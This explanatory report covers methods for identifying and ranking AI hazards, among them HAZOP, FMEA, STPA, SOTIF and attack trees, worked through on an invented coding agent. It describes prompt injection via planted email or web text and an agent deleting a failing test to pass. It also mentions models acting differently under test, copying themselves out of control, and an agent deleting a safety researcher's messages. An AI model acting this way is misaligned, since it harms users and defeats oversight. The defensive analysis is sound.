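# Identifying and ranking hazards from the misuse of AI and from its use outside intended limits

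## What counts as a hazard, and what an adversary changes

Hazard identification means finding the ways a system could cause harm. Organisations then rank these hazards to decide which to deal with first, because they cannot deal with them all at once. Engineers have long done both for aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices. AI systems add two complications. People can use a general-purpose system for hostile purposes that its makers forbid, and the system can behave in ways its makers did not design or foresee, especially in conditions they never tested.

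The basic vocabulary is older than AI and can be explained with a household ladder. A hazard is a "potential source of harm", according to *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. For a ladder, the hazard is a person's height above a hard floor. An event is a change in circumstances, such as the foot of the ladder sliding. The consequence is the result of the event, such as a broken wrist. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be, so a ten-metre ladder carries more risk than a two-metre one even if both slip equally often. A control is a measure that changes the risk, such as fitting rubber feet or having a second person hold the base. The guide divides likelihood into how often people are exposed to the hazard, how often the event happens, and whether people can still avoid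 or limit the harm once it has happened.

Strictly speaking, a hazard is something inherently harmful, like high voltage. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hazards from other sources of risk, such as poor data or unclear authority over decisions. This distinction is hard to apply to AI because a capability such as finding software flaws can protect or harm people, depending on who uses it. "Hazard" here therefore covers any capability, condition or way of using a system that could lead to harm.

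The usual order of work comes from ISO's *Risk management* (2018), known as ISO 31000, which ISO confirmed in 2023 and has since marked for revision. An organisation first sets the scope by deciding which system to assess, in what surroundings, and by what criteria it will judge a risk. Identification then finds the risks, and analysis works out how likely and how severe each one is. Evaluation compares the results with the criteria to decide which risks need action. The last step is to act on those risks, which ISO calls "treatment", and the whole process repeats as knowledge improves. Ziosi and colleagues call the last step "mitigation" instead, because treatment also includes transferring a risk, for example through insurance, or simply accepting it, and neither reduces harm. This report focuses on identification, analysis and evaluation, the steps used to find and rank hazards. It also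 covers scope, because the other steps depend on it, but mostly leaves mitigation aside.

### The intended envelope

Setting the scope means writing down a system's intended envelope, which is the set of users, tasks, settings and permissions for which its makers designed and tested it. The idea comes from self-driving cars, whose engineers specify an "operational design domain", the conditions in which the car should drive properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed specifying an envelope for AI systems in general, covering the field of application, the people involved, the interfaces and the assets at stake. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess a general-purpose model without one, because the model has too many possible applications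 and therefore too many risks. Similarly, aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for certifying vehicles in general.

An envelope is much easier to write for a product than for a bare model. An invented example is a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software largely on its own, which a vendor sells to companies. Its users are the customer's software developers. Its intended tasks are fixing bugs, writing tests, updating the outside code that the customer's programs rely on, and answering questions about the customer's code. It is allowed to read and edit a working copy of that code, run it on a test machine, read the developer's work email and send messages from the account, and open pages on the public web. A developer must approve every change before it reaches the live product. The vendor tested the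 agent on ordinary business software but never on code that controls medical devices or power stations.

The agent's permissions matter as much as the model inside it. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, explains that the model produces only text. A surrounding program sends it the user's request and a list of available tools. When the model's output names a tool, the program runs that tool and returns the result to the model without notifying the user. This cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer. Affordances are what a deployment lets a model do through its tools, permissions and access. The vendor could eliminate a whole family of hazards by removing the coding agent's access to email, without changing the model.

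The envelope provides a baseline, because the makers have some evidence of how the system behaves inside it and much less of how it behaves outside. It does not separate safe use from dangerous use. Khlaaf insists that a system can cause harm while meeting its specification exactly, just as the ladder can slip under someone who has followed every instruction on the label.

### Misuse that a maker should foresee

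People stand on the top step of ladders despite warning labels. Safety standards call this "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which ISO/IEC define as use that the supplier did not intend but that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". The supplier has to consider such behaviour in the design and cannot dismiss it as the customer's fault.

European law has adopted the term. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the online edition of the definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour "or interaction with other systems, including other AI systems". The quoted clause extends the term and would cover a coding agent that goes wrong because another company's agent sends it odd messages. The intended purpose depends on what the provider has put in writing, including sales material,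 so a brochure that exaggerates what a system can do can extend its legal purpose well beyond what the engineers tested.

The European Commission's *Article 9*, from the same edition, requires providers of high-risk systems to estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. *Recital 65*, from the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that providers should describe foreseeable dangers in the instructions but need not give the system extra training for foreseeable misuse. None of this applies yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as employment and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for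 AI inside products that already fall under safety law. A general coding agent would probably belong to neither group.

It is unclear whether crime counts as reasonably foreseeable misuse, because neither definition mentions malice or excludes it. ISO/IEC's examples of predictable users are children, elderly people and people with disabilities, which suggests that the drafters had accidents in mind. But fraud is predictable too, and a regulator could read the Act's wording to include it. To avoid this ambiguity, this report uses "misuse" on its own to mean the use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm, or for a purpose its provider forbids, which is narrower than the legal phrase. Ziosi and colleagues call the methods for anticipating misuse immature and report that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

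### Hostile use, well-meant use and emergent failure

With the coding agent in hand, three cases come apart fairly cleanly.

The first is hostile use. A developer at a customer company might ask the agent for software to break into another firm. An outsider might also turn the agent to a hostile purpose by planting instructions in something it will read. Rescorla gives the example of an innocent user who asks an email agent to summarise a malicious email, which causes the agent to send the user's correspondence to the attacker.

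Well-meant use outside the intended limits is more ordinary. For example, a developer who has been happy with the agent for months might ask it to rework the control software of an insulin pump. The agent may do the job well, but the vendor has no test results to suggest that it will.

Emergent failure is harmful behaviour that nobody designed or asked for, and it can arise from training, scale or interaction with other systems. The coding agent might delete a failing test when told to make it pass. Rescorla cites a real incident in which an agent tried to delete all the messages of a Meta employee who worked on AI safety. Ladders don't fail this way, which is one reason product-safety standards fit AI imperfectly. Emergent failure can also happen when a trained user gives the system a routine task well within its intended limits.

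Other writers divide the field differently. Rescorla uses "safety" where no party is malicious and "security" where at least one is, and concedes that the line blurs. For example, agents sometimes refuse harmless requests, so honest users learn to plead that they will lose their jobs, and a dishonest user might make the same plea to get around a restriction. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), sorts severe harms into four areas, mainly according to who has bad intent. Misuse covers harms where the user has bad intent, and misalignment covers those where the AI system knowingly acts against the developer's intent. Mistakes are harms that the system causes unknowingly, and structural risks arise from many parties interacting, with no single one at fault. Misalignment and many mistakes would count as emergent failure in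 the terms used here. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their areas overlap, since a misaligned system might, for example, recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the developer's control. The categories in the three-way split also overlap, and an analyst should enter a mixed case under both headings rather than argue about where it belongs.

### Why past frequencies mislead

Where there is no adversary, Shah and colleagues expect standard safety engineering, especially testing, to work about as well against AI mistakes as against human ones. They consider severe harm from such mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. The reason is that accident rates are fairly stable, so engineers can count past failures and project them forward. Ladders, for example, slip about as often this year as last year, and publishing the figure does not change it much.

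This method is hard to apply to software even without an adversary. Khlaaf points out that hardware parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, whereas software fails systematically. A design flaw causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur, and an adversary looks for those conditions.

An example with invented numbers shows how far the forecast can go wrong. Say attackers made 100 attempts last year to plant instructions for the coding agent, 90 by email and 10 through web pages, and 10% succeeded by each route, causing ten incidents. The vendor then adds a filter that cuts the success rate of email attempts from 10% to 1%. If attackers carry on as before, next year should bring 90 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.9 incidents, a fall of about four-fifths. If they notice the filter and all move to web pages, next year should bring 100 × 0.1 = 10 incidents, the same as last year. When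 attackers can choose their route, the risk depends on the weakest route still open, but last year's figures reflect the routes they preferred before the filter was added.

*Towards a Reconceptualisation of Cyber Risk* (2018) applies to computer security an argument that the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made about terrorism. A defender's estimate of the chance of attack undermines itself, since an attacker who sees a vigilant defender picks another target. The chance that an attack succeeds depends on moves and countermoves that counts of past attacks do not capture, and the damage depends on what the attacker wants. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, add that terrorists research their options before they act, and conclude that applying methods built for engineered systems to terrorism is generally unjustified. They argue that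 asking experts to allow for the attacker's knowledge may not help, because the resulting estimates can be "worse than useless" when the attacker knows something the analysts do not.

This is disputed. Rios and Rios Insua describe both sides, including Ezell and colleagues' defense of event trees (diagrams that branch from a starting event, with a probability on each branch) for estimating terrorism risk. A compromise is to model the attacker's choice directly. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) describes two versions. The first assumes the most harmful rational attacker and calculates a limit on the damage. The second gives the attacker and defender separate aims and calculates what happens when each responds to the other.

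The objection from terrorism studies is strongest where attackers are few, patient and well informed. It is weaker for mass fraud, where thousands of people try the same trick on everyone and hardly study their victims, so last month's count predicts next month's fairly well. AI misuse includes both kinds of attack, and a single frequency for both will be wrong about at least one. Some emergent failures may also count as adversarial. Shah and colleagues treat a misaligned model as an adversary, and if a model behaves differently under test, a clean test record is weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

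### Threats to a system and threats from it

Analysts usually study adversaries through threat modelling, a term that now covers two different activities. In cybersecurity, a threat model describes who might try to subvert a system, what they are able to do and what they are after. The aim is to protect the system from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, mostly use the term for the study of harm that people could do with the system. Shah and colleagues use misuse threat modelling to identify plausible ways people could cause severe harm with a model. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) defines the term similarly and gives the example of security experts who, with a model's help, build cyber weapons that only states could build before. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety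 Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that uses threat modelling to write scenarios for each catastrophic outcome it has listed.

Khlaaf objected to this borrowing in 2023 because security protects a system from its surroundings, while safety does the reverse. Harms that a model causes therefore call for the methods of safety engineering, which treat threats as one type of hazard among others. The developers' usage has spread anyway, and the objection is somewhat weaker for agents, because one attack can involve both a threat to the system and a threat from it. An attacker who plants instructions in an email first subverts the coding agent and then uses its permissions to harm the customer. A workable threat model therefore describes who could cause harm, by what steps, with what resources and against whom, since the target shows whether the threat is to the system or from it.

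Analysts look for hazards from four starting points. They can start with the system and ask how each part and each use might deviate from what the makers intended. They can start with the adversary and work out who would want to misuse the system and how. They can start with the model and test it for dangerous capabilities, often against capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger set safeguards. Or they can start with past incidents, misuse reports and catalogues of known risks. To rank the hazards, some analysts rely on experts' judgement to rate likelihood and severity, often on a grid called a risk matrix. Others break a harm scenario into steps, quantify each step and calculate the expected harm.

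## Starting from the system: how designs and uses can deviate

Safety engineers start from the system because many accidents happen without any part breaking. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. A ferry moves cars while their engines are off, so the devices worked as designed and disabled the rental cars on board. The ferry system stopped running until enough tow trucks had arrived to haul the cars ashore.

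The Mars Polar Lander was a more expensive case. Its software was meant to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. Engineers expected the sensors to give false signals as the legs unfolded, but nobody had put this in the software's requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running yet. But the programmers had set it to start early to even out the load on the processor, and a false signal made it shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

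Leveson and Thomas blame the traditional way of analysing safety, which is to take a system apart, study each piece and add up the results. That works if the pieces behave the same alone as together and do not affect each other through feedback. Older electromechanical machines came close enough to meeting these conditions, but systems full of software and people do not. Their safety has to be treated as a property of the whole system, including the staff, the procedures and the company's incentives. The coding agent and the busy developer who approves its changes form such a system.

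Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, reach a similar view through normal accident theory, which Charles Perrow set out in 1984. According to this theory, accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, so trouble in one part quickly spreads to others. Operators cannot understand such an accident while it is happening. Williams and Yampolskiy argue that AI components make these accidents more common because they make a system harder to understand.

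A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain that developers of frontier AI mostly base their safety cases on a finished model having done nothing bad in their own tests. Aircraft engineers also run tests, including of what a bird does to a propeller, but these are only one step in a safety argument based on decisions made throughout the aircraft's design. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to start by scoping the system and identifying its hazards, and to continue this work until the system is retired.

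### Guidewords and what-ifs

Chemical engineers at the British company ICI developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the 1960s. A small team that knows the plant goes through it pipe by pipe and pairs each intended function of the pipe with guidewords from a short list, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". "No flow" and "reverse flow" are two deviations from the design. For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what would result and what safeguards already exist. The guidewords force the team to consider cases that nobody would otherwise have thought worth raising.

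The method works on software if analysts examine functions instead of pipes. One of the coding agent's functions is to update packages (ready-made code written by others). A HAZOP of that function might produce the following.

| Guideword | Deviation | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| No | The agent skips the update | A known security flaw stays open |
| More | It also updates packages that nobody asked it to touch | Working programs break |
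| Less | It updates the package in some programs but not in others | Staff believe they have closed a flaw that is still half open |
| As well as | The new package brings further packages with it | Code that nobody has examined runs on the test machine |
| Reverse | It returns to an older version to make a test pass | A flaw that the customer had fixed comes back |
| Other than | It installs a package with a similar name by a different author | A stranger's code enters the product |
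| Early | It installs a new version minutes after release | A faulty or tampered version arrives before anyone can raise the alarm |

Three of the rows ("as well as", "other than" and "early") describe deviations that could let in hostile code, although the team did not have to imagine an attacker to find them. The table also depends heavily on what the person filling it in knows. Someone who had never heard of lookalike packages would probably leave "other than" blank.

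HAZOP is slow, and a team in a hurry can use the structured what-if technique (SWIFT) instead. The leader divides the system into larger pieces and asks the group "what if" questions, using a checklist of topics such as timing, staffing and outside services. For example, the leader might ask, "What if a developer leaves the company while the agent is still working from that developer's account?" No guideword in the table leads very directly to that question. SWIFT is less thorough than HAZOP and relies even more on the experience of the people present.

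Neither technique is practical for combinations of deviations. If the coding agent has twelve functions, applying seven guidewords to each gives 84 deviations. A patient team can discuss those in a few days, but they form 84 × 83 / 2 = 3,486 pairs, too many for any team to discuss. The Mars lander crashed because of two deviations in combination, the false signals from the legs and the program that started early.

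### Failure modes and their scores

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is older and narrower than HAZOP. Engineers have used it since the 1940s, at first in military technology. They list what each part should do, how it could fail, what the effect would be and what could cause it. In the usual procedure, as *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes it, the team also scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and detection. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and deals first with the failures that have the highest numbers.

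The coding agent's filter for planted instructions in email can fail by letting an instruction through, after which the agent acts on an outsider's orders. With invented scores of 8 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 9 for detection, this failure's risk priority number is 8 × 5 × 9 = 360. A failure in which the agent writes code that will not run might score 2 × 7 × 1 = 14, since the developer would notice at once. The detection score must be higher for failures that are harder to detect, with 10 for one that nobody is likely to catch. Rismani and colleagues give the scale the other way round, which would push the most obvious failures up the list.

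FMEA suits parts with a clear function, such as the email filter, but it suits the model itself much less well. One research scientist told Rismani and colleagues that a large model's functions are spread throughout it, leaving no boundaries to examine. FMEA also does not help with the ferry case, because no part failed.

### Commands, feedback and the approval of a change

Leveson and her colleagues built System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to deal with harm from interactions. Analysts start with the losses people find unacceptable and work down, instead of working up from the parts. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), which applied STPA and FMEA to text-to-image models, describes another difference, which is that STPA does not consider the likelihood of a risk.

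The analysis begins with losses, which can be anything that matters to the people concerned. For a customer of the coding agent, they would include the loss of its trade secrets or of a working product. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. For a nuclear plant, the hazard is the escape of radioactive material, because the designers can control that but not the wind. For the agent, one hazard is that a change reaches the live product without a check by someone who understands it. The design must therefore enforce the constraint that no change goes live without such a check. Leveson and Thomas advise listing no more than about seven to ten hazards at this stage and leaving their causes for later.

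Next the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs what, with commands running down the page and feedback running up. Every controller, human or machine, has a process model, a picture of what it controls. The developer controls the agent, the agent controls the working copy of the code, and the vendor controls the agent less directly by updating the AI model and setting the agent's permissions. Drawing the diagram can immediately expose a problem, such as a person who has to make a decision but receives no information to base it on.

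Then the analysts take each command and look for ways in which it could be unsafe. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four of them. Applied to one command, the developer's approval of a change, they give these hazards:

1. Nobody gives the command when safety requires it. The developer sits on an urgent security fix, and the flaw stays open.
2. Someone gives the command when it is unsafe. The developer approves a change in which the agent has deleted a failing test.
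3. The command comes too early or too late. The developer approves the change before the tests have finished.
4. The command stops too soon or lasts too long. The developer grants a blanket approval for one afternoon's work and forgets to withdraw it, so next week's changes go live unread.

The HAZOP table contains none of these because it covered only what the agent does, and this action is the developer's. A HAZOP team could have added the developer's approval as a separate function. STPA makes the omission less likely because its diagram includes people from the start.

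The last step is to work out loss scenarios, which are the reasons an unsafe command might occur. A competent developer who approves a bad change, for example, probably judged it by the agent's own summary and the test report. If the agent has deleted the failing test, the report correctly shows that all the remaining tests pass, but the developer can't tell from it that the change is bad. One design requirement is therefore to keep the list of tests somewhere the agent cannot edit.

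Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* that frequent requests for confirmation wear users down until they approve out of habit. Organisations similarly become less careful. Williams and Yampolskiy cite research on "practical drift", the "slow steady uncoupling of local practice from written procedure", in which a good safety record encourages people to cut corners. A vendor that relies on the developer's approval should therefore expect that safeguard to weaken the longer nothing goes wrong.

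Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the scenarios that the others found, plus many more, and took much less time and money. This claim calls for some caution because they developed the method and refer readers to workshops devoted to it for the details. Their most interesting evidence comes from cases where analysts examined a system without knowing that it had already had an accident, and only STPA led them to the cause. This is a fair test of a method for finding hazards, and it would be easy to repeat for AI systems that have failed in public.

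### Hazards in a system that works as designed

When car makers began to sell cars that partly drive themselves, they had to deal with harm that occurs without a malfunction. ISO 26262, the main standard for electronics in cars, deals with malfunctions, but a working camera can still miss a pedestrian when the sun is low. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such harm under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. This includes harm from foreseeable misuse, such as when a driver falls asleep while using an assistance system that needs supervision. Deliberate attacks are covered by cybersecurity standards instead.

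Under SOTIF, engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they already know of them and whether they are hazardous. Known, harmless scenarios need little more than confirmation. Known hazards require a better design or limits on where the car may drive. Unknown hazards are the most difficult group, and engineers look for them through analysis, simulation and long test drives. The rental car on the ferry was once a hazard of this kind. Unknown, harmless scenarios are not a concern. The aim is to shrink both hazardous groups until the remaining risk is acceptable.

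The coding agent's vendor could sort its scenarios in the same way. Bug fixes in ordinary business software would be known and harmless, and web pages with planted instructions would be known and hazardous. Sorting them would also get the vendor used to treating a clean test record as information about known scenarios only, which is close to what Feakins and colleagues ask of frontier developers.

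The way of measuring progress carries over badly to AI systems. Roads, weather and traffic vary enormously, but driving is one task, and a car maker can estimate roughly how much of it the test fleet has covered. Nobody knows how to do this for every request that a person might type. Scenarios also move between groups when the vendor replaces the model, because behaviour that was safe under the old model has to be checked again. Drivers come across unknown road hazards by chance, but thousands of people may be looking for the unknown hazards in an AI system.

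### Trials on AI systems

*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt by OpenAI to apply hazard analysis to a language model. The model, Codex, wrote computer code, and the team assumed that people would reach it through a programming interface or GitHub's Copilot assistant. They tested what Codex could do before looking for hazards, because an ordinary assessment assumes that engineers already know a system's abilities and limits, and with language models they did not. They acknowledged that this order may seem backwards. In the tests, Codex could handle two or three interdependent variables, struggled with four or more, and never produced correct code for tasks in which several processes run at once.

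The team then looked for hazards from many sources, including uses of the model, its design, the law and the economy. It rated each hazard by severity and probability, mostly on judgement, because it had little data. Before any controls, it gave two of three sample hazards a rating that meant "stop operations and rectify immediately". One was Codex writing code with built-in bias, such as a program that assumes there are only two genders. The other was Codex responding to a user's buggy code with more buggy code. The proposed controls lowered the probability of both by one step, which left senior managers to decide whether to accept the hazards.

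The third sample hazard was that Codex might help hostile groups build weapons or aerospace systems. Khlaaf and colleagues rated it catastrophic but thought it improbable because Codex could handle only small, tightly specified problems. That reason no longer holds, since coding agents now build and rewrite large systems. The team did warn that the risk might grow as the model advanced. Its list of hazards has held up much better than its ratings. For example, the hazard it called "falling asleep at the wheel" was that programmers would trust the model so much that they stopped checking its work, which is exactly the coding agent's approval problem.

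In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied the full STPA procedure to three very different systems. One used a simple statistical model to warn Dutch clinicians of sepsis in premature babies. Another, under development in Canada, learned to adjust insulin doses for people with diabetes without a human in the loop. The third used text-to-image models to draw storyboards for videos. The lead author gathered information from the people involved, including by meeting two researchers on the insulin system monthly for eight months, and produced nine control diagrams.

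The steps transferred more easily than one might expect. The four kinds of unsafe command needed hardly any change, but the list of losses had to grow to include privacy, creativity and a physician's reputation. The wider view can reveal hazards that an audit of the model alone could miss. In the sepsis system, the model's accuracy could be acceptable and a baby could still come to harm because a clinician misread the alarm or trusted it too much. If the hospital requires its physicians to act on the alarm, the software is in effect controlling them, however it is labelled. The study also found a type of scenario that traditional STPA does not usually consider, in which safeguards fail to keep up with retraining, updates or wider use.

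The study provides decent evidence that analysts can use STPA on AI systems, but weaker evidence that STPA finds hazards other methods miss. The lead author did the analyses and checked the results against the literature and with experts, which favours hazards that were already known. None of the three systems was an agent. The study acknowledges that results depend on the analyst's values, and suggests that several analysts with different backgrounds compare their lists.

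Doshi and colleagues analysed a small agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. It has three tools, which list events, change events and send email. In their example, the user books a treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent correctly moves the meeting, but it also emails the user's colleagues about the treatment. No attacker is involved, and each tool works correctly. The team started from what each person values and derived a loss (private information leaks), a behaviour that leads to it (private details in an email) and a requirement (notifications contain only essential details unless the user agrees otherwise).

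They then turned the requirement into a rule that a separate program could enforce: no email may contain event details that are private to someone other than the recipient. Checking software tested a formal model of the agent over sequences of limited length. It quickly found leaks without the rule and none with it, and the rule still let harmless tasks through. This result is stronger than a filter that catches most leaks, but it holds for a model of the agent, not yet for a working product. It also assumes that every piece of data has a correct privacy label, and the team acknowledges that such labels take a lot of work to produce or are unreliable.

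Analysts have begun to use language models to search for hazards, and these tools need examining too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes how a team applied STPA to such a tool, which it had built itself. The hazards included an unlogged model call, rules that changed between runs, a report emailed with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that steered the whole analysis. Most of these concern the program around the model, so a better model would not remove them.

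Companies might not use these methods. In 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Each heard a five-minute introduction to FMEA and to STPA and discussed each method for about ten minutes, so their opinions were first impressions. They liked the structure but doubted that product teams, whose rewards depend on launches, would make time for the methods. One product manager called them "so far from where our engineering culture is at". A research scientist added that it is very hard to get people to write down a model of the entire system, which STPA requires.

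### Whether a general-purpose model has a design intent

The same interviewees raised the most important objection when they asked how these methods would work on a system with no defined application, or with a great many. A deviation such as "more flow than intended" can be identified only if someone intended a certain flow. A language model that writes poems, contracts and code has no intended amount of anything to deviate from.

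This is a serious problem for HAZOP and FMEA, which both compare behaviour with a specification, but a smaller one for STPA. Leveson and Thomas define hazards by the losses that follow, and they warn analysts not to assume that a system's specified functions are safe. A leak of trade secrets is a loss whether or not anyone specified what the model was for. STPA still needs a boundary and somebody inside it with the power to change things. When Rismani and colleagues analysed the text-to-image platform, they found "use of the demo" too vague, so they drew the boundary around making and publishing a particular storyboard.

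That choice reflects the usual reply to the objection, which is that the model may have no design intent, but each deployment has one, recorded in its intended envelope. The HAZOP table was possible only because updating a package is a well-defined task. Doshi and colleagues likewise consider only agents built for one task, and argue that the wide scope of a general-purpose agent makes precise safety requirements hard to state.

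In *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues at IBM (2025) argue that a model's use determines which of its risks matter. A model's tendency to make things up is a serious problem when it summarizes a legal contract but may be irrelevant when it helps brainstorm a story. To try to build a routine for identifying the relevant risks, the group took five risks from an IBM catalogue and asked five AI risk researchers, one of them a co-author, under what conditions each risk should count as a possibility. The researchers named fourteen conditions, which the group turned into questions to ask when someone defines the use, when the company acquires a model, and when developers combine the two.

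Piorkowski and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that answers questions at a visitor centre. The project's owner describes the problem, the users and the people affected. A data scientist then checks the model's documentation for signs that its developer screened the training data for toxic material. Often the documentation won't mention screening, and in that case Piorkowski and colleagues would flag toxic output as a potential risk. The questionnaires produce an unranked list for people to review. The group offers them as a sketch and reports no trial on a real project, so nobody knows yet how many hazards they would miss.

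This reply works for a product's vendor but not for the developer of the model inside it. The developer may supply thousands of vendors and cannot run a HAZOP for each one. Yet some of its decisions, such as what to leave out of the training data, affect them all. Effects that build up across many deployments, such as lost jobs, don't come from any single use, and Piorkowski and colleagues leave them to other methods. Ziosi and colleagues add that decision-makers must consider more than the intended uses of frontier systems, because what a model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect.

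A description of intended use is also a poor guide to people who were never meant to be involved. The visitor-centre questionnaire flags planted instructions as a risk because strangers, who may be malicious, can type to the chatbot and see its answers. Piorkowski and colleagues suggest that such attacks matter less when a company uses a model internally with controls on its use. The coding agent is internal, but it reads email from anyone who knows a developer's address. An outsider who plants instructions in an email is not a user and doesn't need to see a reply, so a vendor who answered the questionnaire honestly for the coding agent could conclude that the risk was small.

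## Starting from the adversary: who would misuse the system, and how

Security analysts start with the people who might want to do harm, including those a description of intended use leaves out, such as the outsider with the planted email. They argue that deliberate harm is easier to search for than an accident because someone plans it. Accidents can come from endless coincidences, such as a rental car on a ferry, whereas an attacker has an aim, limited resources and usually a preference for the easiest route. An analyst who knows that a fraud gang wants quick money and writes poor English can set aside most of what the gang could in theory do with an AI model and examine the rest closely.

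Attackers' aims alone don't narrow the search much, because many people who would like to do serious harm never manage it. They lack skill, time, money, materials or helpers they can trust. Whichever of these stops an attacker first is that attacker's bottleneck. The analyst therefore asks which bottleneck an AI system removes, and for whom.

An AI model could multiply the harm an adversary does or barely change it, depending on which task it takes over. In a hypothetical gang, three fraudsters work a total of 120 hours a week. They take an hour to write a convincing personal message to one target, and one target in twenty falls for it. Getting the money out of each victim takes another four hours. Each victim therefore takes 20 + 4 = 24 hours, and the gang can defraud five people a week. If a model writes the messages instantly, each victim takes four hours and the gang can defraud 30. If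 the model handles the money instead, each victim takes 20 hours and the gang can defraud six. Once a model writes the messages, handling the money becomes the bottleneck, so the analyst has to ask whether AI can do that too.

AI seems to be removing labour as the bottleneck in computer break-ins. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, describes attackers who use software built on language models to automate stages of an intrusion. CISA has responded to numerous such incidents at federal agencies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. It found that the attackers use the same tactics against the same vulnerabilities as before, but work faster and reach more organisations. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quotes a similar finding from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre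 (NCSC). The weaknesses were not new and attackers could already get everything the agents' tools gave them, but they could now attack more quickly, persistently and cheaply.

Terrorist groups have different bottlenecks. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point argues that they have historically preferred cheap, reliable technology that is easy to adapt, and that many of the AI threats analysts anticipate remain hypothetical. But chatbots can fairly be described as cheap, reliable and adaptable. Former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, said in interviews for *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) that they had begun using AI years earlier.

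### Misuse cases and attack trees

Software engineers often describe what a program should do through "use cases", short stories in which a user reaches a goal. Guttorm Sindre and Andreas Opdahl added the "misuse case", a story in which someone harms the system or its owners. The analyst lists what is worth protecting, sets a security goal for each item, asks who might want to defeat that goal and how, assesses the resulting risks, and writes requirements to deal with them. The analyst also draws use cases and misuse cases on the same diagram, to show which use cases a misuse case threatens and which new use cases could mitigate the threat.

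In one use case for the coding agent, a developer asks for a summary of the day's email. An outsider threatens this use case by sending an email with planted instructions. The vendor adds a use case in which the agent asks the developer before it sends anything outside the company. The outsider then writes the email so that the request looks routine, and the developer agrees. The method is most useful for working out how an attacker would respond to each defence. Its weakness is that it has no rules for deciding which stories to write or when to stop. Industry has not adopted it widely.

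Attack trees have more structure. Bruce Schneier, an American security specialist, popularised them in 1999. The analyst writes the attacker's goal at the top and divides it into the steps that would achieve it. Some steps are alternatives, of which the attacker needs only one, while others are all required. A small tree for the coding agent might start with the goal of getting the agent to do serious harm on the attacker's behalf and divide it into two branches.

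1. A hostile customer directs the agent. The customer must do all of these:
   - get access, by buying a subscription or by taking over a developer's account
   - get the agent to accept forbidden work, by presenting it as legitimate or by dividing it into pieces that look harmless
   - finish before the vendor notices
2. An outsider directs the agent. The outsider must do all of these:
   - put text where the agent will read it, in an email, on a web page or in an outside package
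   - get the agent to treat that text as an instruction
   - turn the agent's obedience into harm, through an email it sends, a web page it contacts or a code change that a developer approves

The customer has 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 routes to the goal and the outsider has 3 × 1 × 3 = 9. If the vendor removes the agent's access to email, the outsider loses one way in and one way out, which leaves 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 routes. An agent that never obeyed planted text would close all nine, since every route depends on that step, but a filter only makes the agent less likely to obey. None of these measures affects the hostile customer, who doesn't need to plant text. The vendor has to stop that person by controlling who gets an account, training the agent to refuse and watching for suspicious work.

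The number of remaining routes does not measure risk, because those four may include the easiest. Analysts can estimate risk by assigning a cost or a probability to each step, but this ranks hazards rather than finding them. A tree also contains only the branches that somebody thought of, and this one is missing at least one important branch.

### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

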